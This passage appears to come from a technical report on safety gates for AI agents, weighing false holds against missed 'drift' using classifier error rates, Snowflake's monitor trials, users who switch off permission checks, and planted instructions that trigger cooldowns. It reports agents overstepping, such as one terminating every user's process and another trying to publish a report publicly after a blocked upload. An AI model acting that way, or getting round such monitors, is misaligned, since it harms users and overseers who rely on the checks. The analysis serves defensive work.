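Each row is a single scripted sequence under fixed scoring rules. The experiments show the fault and its repair, but not how often real agents would encounter the fault.

Fernandez acknowledges that separate counts let an agent spread its requests over many contexts and stay below the rate limit in each, although repeated requests in any one context still add points. The fix is also incomplete, because the count of past denials and the cooldown still apply to the whole agent, so denials for one type of action can block all the others. Fernandez suggests separate cooldowns for unrelated types of action.

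The accounts-payable agent's drift score also mixes contexts. In the payment freeze described earlier, the lack of payments would have put vendor look-ups on hold as well.

Fernandez separately reports a false-denial rate of zero, based on two tests. In one, Fernandez ran 20 varied requests through five sets of thresholds. Even the strictest set, which approved requests only up to 29 points instead of the default 39, denied none of the requests that the default settings approved, though it sent some of them to a person. The other test was the simulated attack described earlier, after which the harmless tools still worked.

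This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because twenty requests is a small sample. The first part is a stateless baseline, so it leaves out the accumulated history that caused the false denial in experiment 7. Requests sent to a person don't count as false denials, although each adds to the review backlog. In the second part, Fernandez classes the denial of system audits after the attack as intended, so it doesn't count as a false denial either.

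### Error rates in deployed systems

The best-documented figures come from Claude Code's auto mode and describe decisions about single actions, not holds on whole agents. By November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic measured the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The first stage, a quick yes-or-no check, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A second stage, which reasons about whatever the first one flags, reduced this to 0.4%. Anthropic's employees may work differently from its customers, and the employees' systems may be easier for the classifier to judge.

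Independent researchers found much higher rates of false holds on harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling "stale" jobs when similar jobs belonged to someone else. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of the 111 safe ones, auto mode blocked 22, or 19.8%. Because auto mode lets the agent edit files in its project without a check, only 69 of the safe actions reached the classifier, which blocked 31.9% of them.

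The classifier blocked 34.8% of safe actions in high-risk settings, such as a production queue, compared with 9.2% in low-risk settings, such as a development queue. More than half of the 22 wrong blocks involved requests to restart services. A language model labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

Ji and colleagues say their results aren't comparable with Anthropic's because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The two studies suggest that the false-alarm rate depends on the workload as well as the classifier. A company whose agents mostly restart production services should expect a false-alarm rate above 0.4%.

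Anthropic has since given the classifier more context about the systems it protects, after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks. Anthropic reports that the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. The same post doesn't include a new rate for wrong blocks, so it isn't clear whether the classifier now blocks more harmless work.

Customers' figures are less informative. Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, reports that at Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, the team's own analysis found a denial in about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May 2026. Vorwerck treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. However, if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, mistakes alone would put a denial in about 10% of sessions with 25 harmless actions each. One Gusto engineer said the block he met was justified, but someone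 would have to review a sample of the denials to find out how typical that was.

Snowflake, a data-platform company, has published figures for a monitor that examines whole sequences of agent actions, which makes it closer to a drift score. A small model screens each sequence, and a larger one reviews those the small model flags, using added context such as the user's role and authorised tasks. The monitor raises flags for security staff, and Snowflake doesn't describe an automatic hold.

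In a trial on about 12,000 action sequences from engineering staff, the monitor flagged three people. One flag was correct, because an agent had terminated a process for every user of a cloud workspace. The other two were triggered by ordinary software development that resembled a network scan. One correct flag in three would be better than the 18% in the example, but three cases are far too few to establish a rate. Snowflake also counts people rather than sequences here, and doesn't say how many people took part.

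In regular use, the monitor processes about 18,000 sequences a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them. That could be up to 36 flags a day, or nine hours of work if each takes 15 minutes. Snowflake doesn't report how many of these flags were correct.

### Users who work around the gate

People who find a gate too strict may stop using it. Check Point warns of this for security controls that interrupt work too easily, and Anthropic's data on permission prompts show something similar. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules cover programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. At some point, 62% of users had also switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about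 shell commands.

Those users were avoiding frequent prompts. Drift holds are rarer and longer, so the numbers don't apply directly, but people still have an incentive to avoid the interruption. A finance employee whose agent stops every month-end might run the batch under another agent's identity, or ask for a trigger level of 0.2.

Each workaround also leaves some work unsupervised. If a quarter of sessions bypass a gate that detects 90% of drift, and drift is as common in those sessions as in the rest, overall detection falls to about 68%. Estimates of the harm from a false hold should include some of this loss.

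While auto mode is on, it limits one type of workaround by ignoring rules broad enough to let any command run, though it keeps narrower ones. A company could similarly let employees exempt a particular supplier's invoices from the drift score, but not the whole payment tool. The company should also count the sessions that bypass the gate, since holds may fall only because people are avoiding it.

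### Holds that outsiders provoke

Agents read material from strangers, such as invoices, emails and web pages. If that material can change what an agent tries to do, it may also trigger a hold. Websites that lock an account after several wrong passwords have the same weakness, because a stranger can lock out the owner.

In Fernandez's demonstration, the planted instruction moved no money, but it triggered a cooldown that stopped all of the agent's work. The gate was right to react, since the agent was trying to follow the instruction. Still, the cooldown affected anyone waiting for a legitimate payment just as a false hold would have.

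Releasing agents sooner would shorten such an interruption, but it would also help an attacker who had gained control of an agent. Limiting how much one outside source can stop is safer. The company can process invoices from unknown senders in separate sessions, so that a hold there doesn't stop payments to regular suppliers. It can also let staff make urgent payments manually, and show the reviewer whether the actions that raised the score all trace back to one sender.

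### Narrower holds and second checks

The cost rule also applies to the choice between a full hold and a narrower one. Suppose that blocking only payments and changes of bank details prevents 90% of the payment agent's possible loss and costs 10% as much when it is a mistake. A full hold then adds $270 to the cost of a mistake and prevents a further $2,000 of loss, so it is worth using only if the probability that the alarm is correct exceeds 270/2,270, or about 12%. The partial hold is therefore better at 5%, and the full hold is better for an average alarm, at 18%.

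A second check before the hold can remove most false alarms. In Anthropic's two-stage classifier, the second stage cleared about 95% of the first stage's wrong blocks, but it also cleared some dangerous actions. The classifier missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases mentioned earlier with the first stage alone, and 17% with both.

If a second check had the same effect on the 1,000 sessions, the gate would hold about five a day instead of 24, and 81% of them would be drifting. It would also release one more drifting session every two days. This would be well worth it for the research agent. For the payment agent, avoiding 19 false holds would save about $5,700 a day, but the extra missed drift would cost about $10,000 a day.

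Under the cost rule, the company should not release the payment agent outright when the second check clears an alarm, because 2.6% of cleared alarms are still real and the agent's limit is 1.5%. The company should instead use the second check to decide which holds to review first, or to replace a full hold with a partial one. If a backlog raised the cost of a false hold to $3,000, the limit would rise to 13% and releasing the cleared agents would be right. These results use error rates from a different task and are based partly on 52 cases, so a company would need to repeat the calculation with its own data.

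### Planned-change notices and trial runs

Someone usually knows about a month-end batch or a new tool before it reaches the agent, and can send the gate a planned-change notice in advance. A notice for the batch might allow up to 70 payments between the 29th and the 31st, each under $5,000 and only to vendors whose bank details haven't changed that month. On those days, the gate would compare the agent's activity with previous month-ends, then return to the usual baseline.

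Snowflake's second trial suggests that this type of context can make a large difference. Over three weeks, its monitor examined about 6,000 sessions by staff whose job was to attack the company's own systems. It first found risky activity by every one of them. Once it accounted for what each person was authorized to test, it issued no alerts. The trial provides little evidence about detection, however, because a monitor that ignored everything these people did would also have issued no alerts.

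A notice can also hide real drift, since a fraudulent payment looks less unusual among 70 genuine ones. The notice should therefore come from someone outside the agent's workflow, limit amounts and recipients, and expire automatically.

A trial run without enforcement shows how many unplanned changes remain. The gate computes scores and records the holds it would have placed, but lets the agents continue. With 1,000 sessions a day, one day would give about 20 false alarms, enough to estimate the false-alarm rate as between roughly 1.2% and 3.1%. The trial should still last at least a month so that it includes a month-end. Over 20 working days, it would produce nearly 500 alarms. Reviewing a random 100 of them would give the share that were false to within about eight percentage points.

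Missed drift is much harder to measure. In the example, only about one in 2,000 sessions without an alarm is drifting, so a reviewer could read hundreds and find no drift. Snowflake had three reasoning models examine every sequence in its evaluation, including those its monitor considered harmless, and sent disagreements to people. This requires less human work than having people review everything, but it would still miss drift that all three models overlook. The company can also insert sessions with known drift and count how many the gate catches.

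The drift rule does not protect agents during a trial, so the checks for forbidden and irreversible actions should stay on. Fernandez recommends adjusting the protocol's limits to observed denial rates and to the bursts of requests that legitimate agents normally make. A company that sets its trigger level this way should adjust it again after every large change in the work.

### Steering to a safe alternative

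With steering, the gate blocks a dangerous action and suggests a safe way to continue the task. Check Point recommends steering for the more common problem of agents that pursue a legitimate goal too eagerly, but would still stop an agent immediately if an attacker had taken control of it.

According to ETN, Check Point found in its own experiments that offering a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and that agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did with no protection. ETN gives no figures or sample sizes. The experiments were done in a research setting, and Check Point sells security products, so the result needs independent confirmation. The experiments also tested attacks, while Check Point's main argument for steering is about overeager agents.

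Anthropic lets Claude continue after a block, which is a form of steering already in wide use. In one internal case, an upload to a company drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and the user was asked what to do next. The safe alternative was easy to identify because a single action was clearly wrong.

Drift is harder to steer because the fault may lie in the overall pattern of actions. If the accounts-payable agent has stopped looking up vendors before it pays them, the gate can require a look-up before each payment and let the batch continue. If suppliers have been splitting invoices, the gate can combine each supplier's invoices and send any large total to a person. Both remedies depend on knowing what has changed. When the score passes 0.07 and nobody can yet explain why, the gate has no safe alternative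 to suggest, and the company must again choose between a partial and a full hold.
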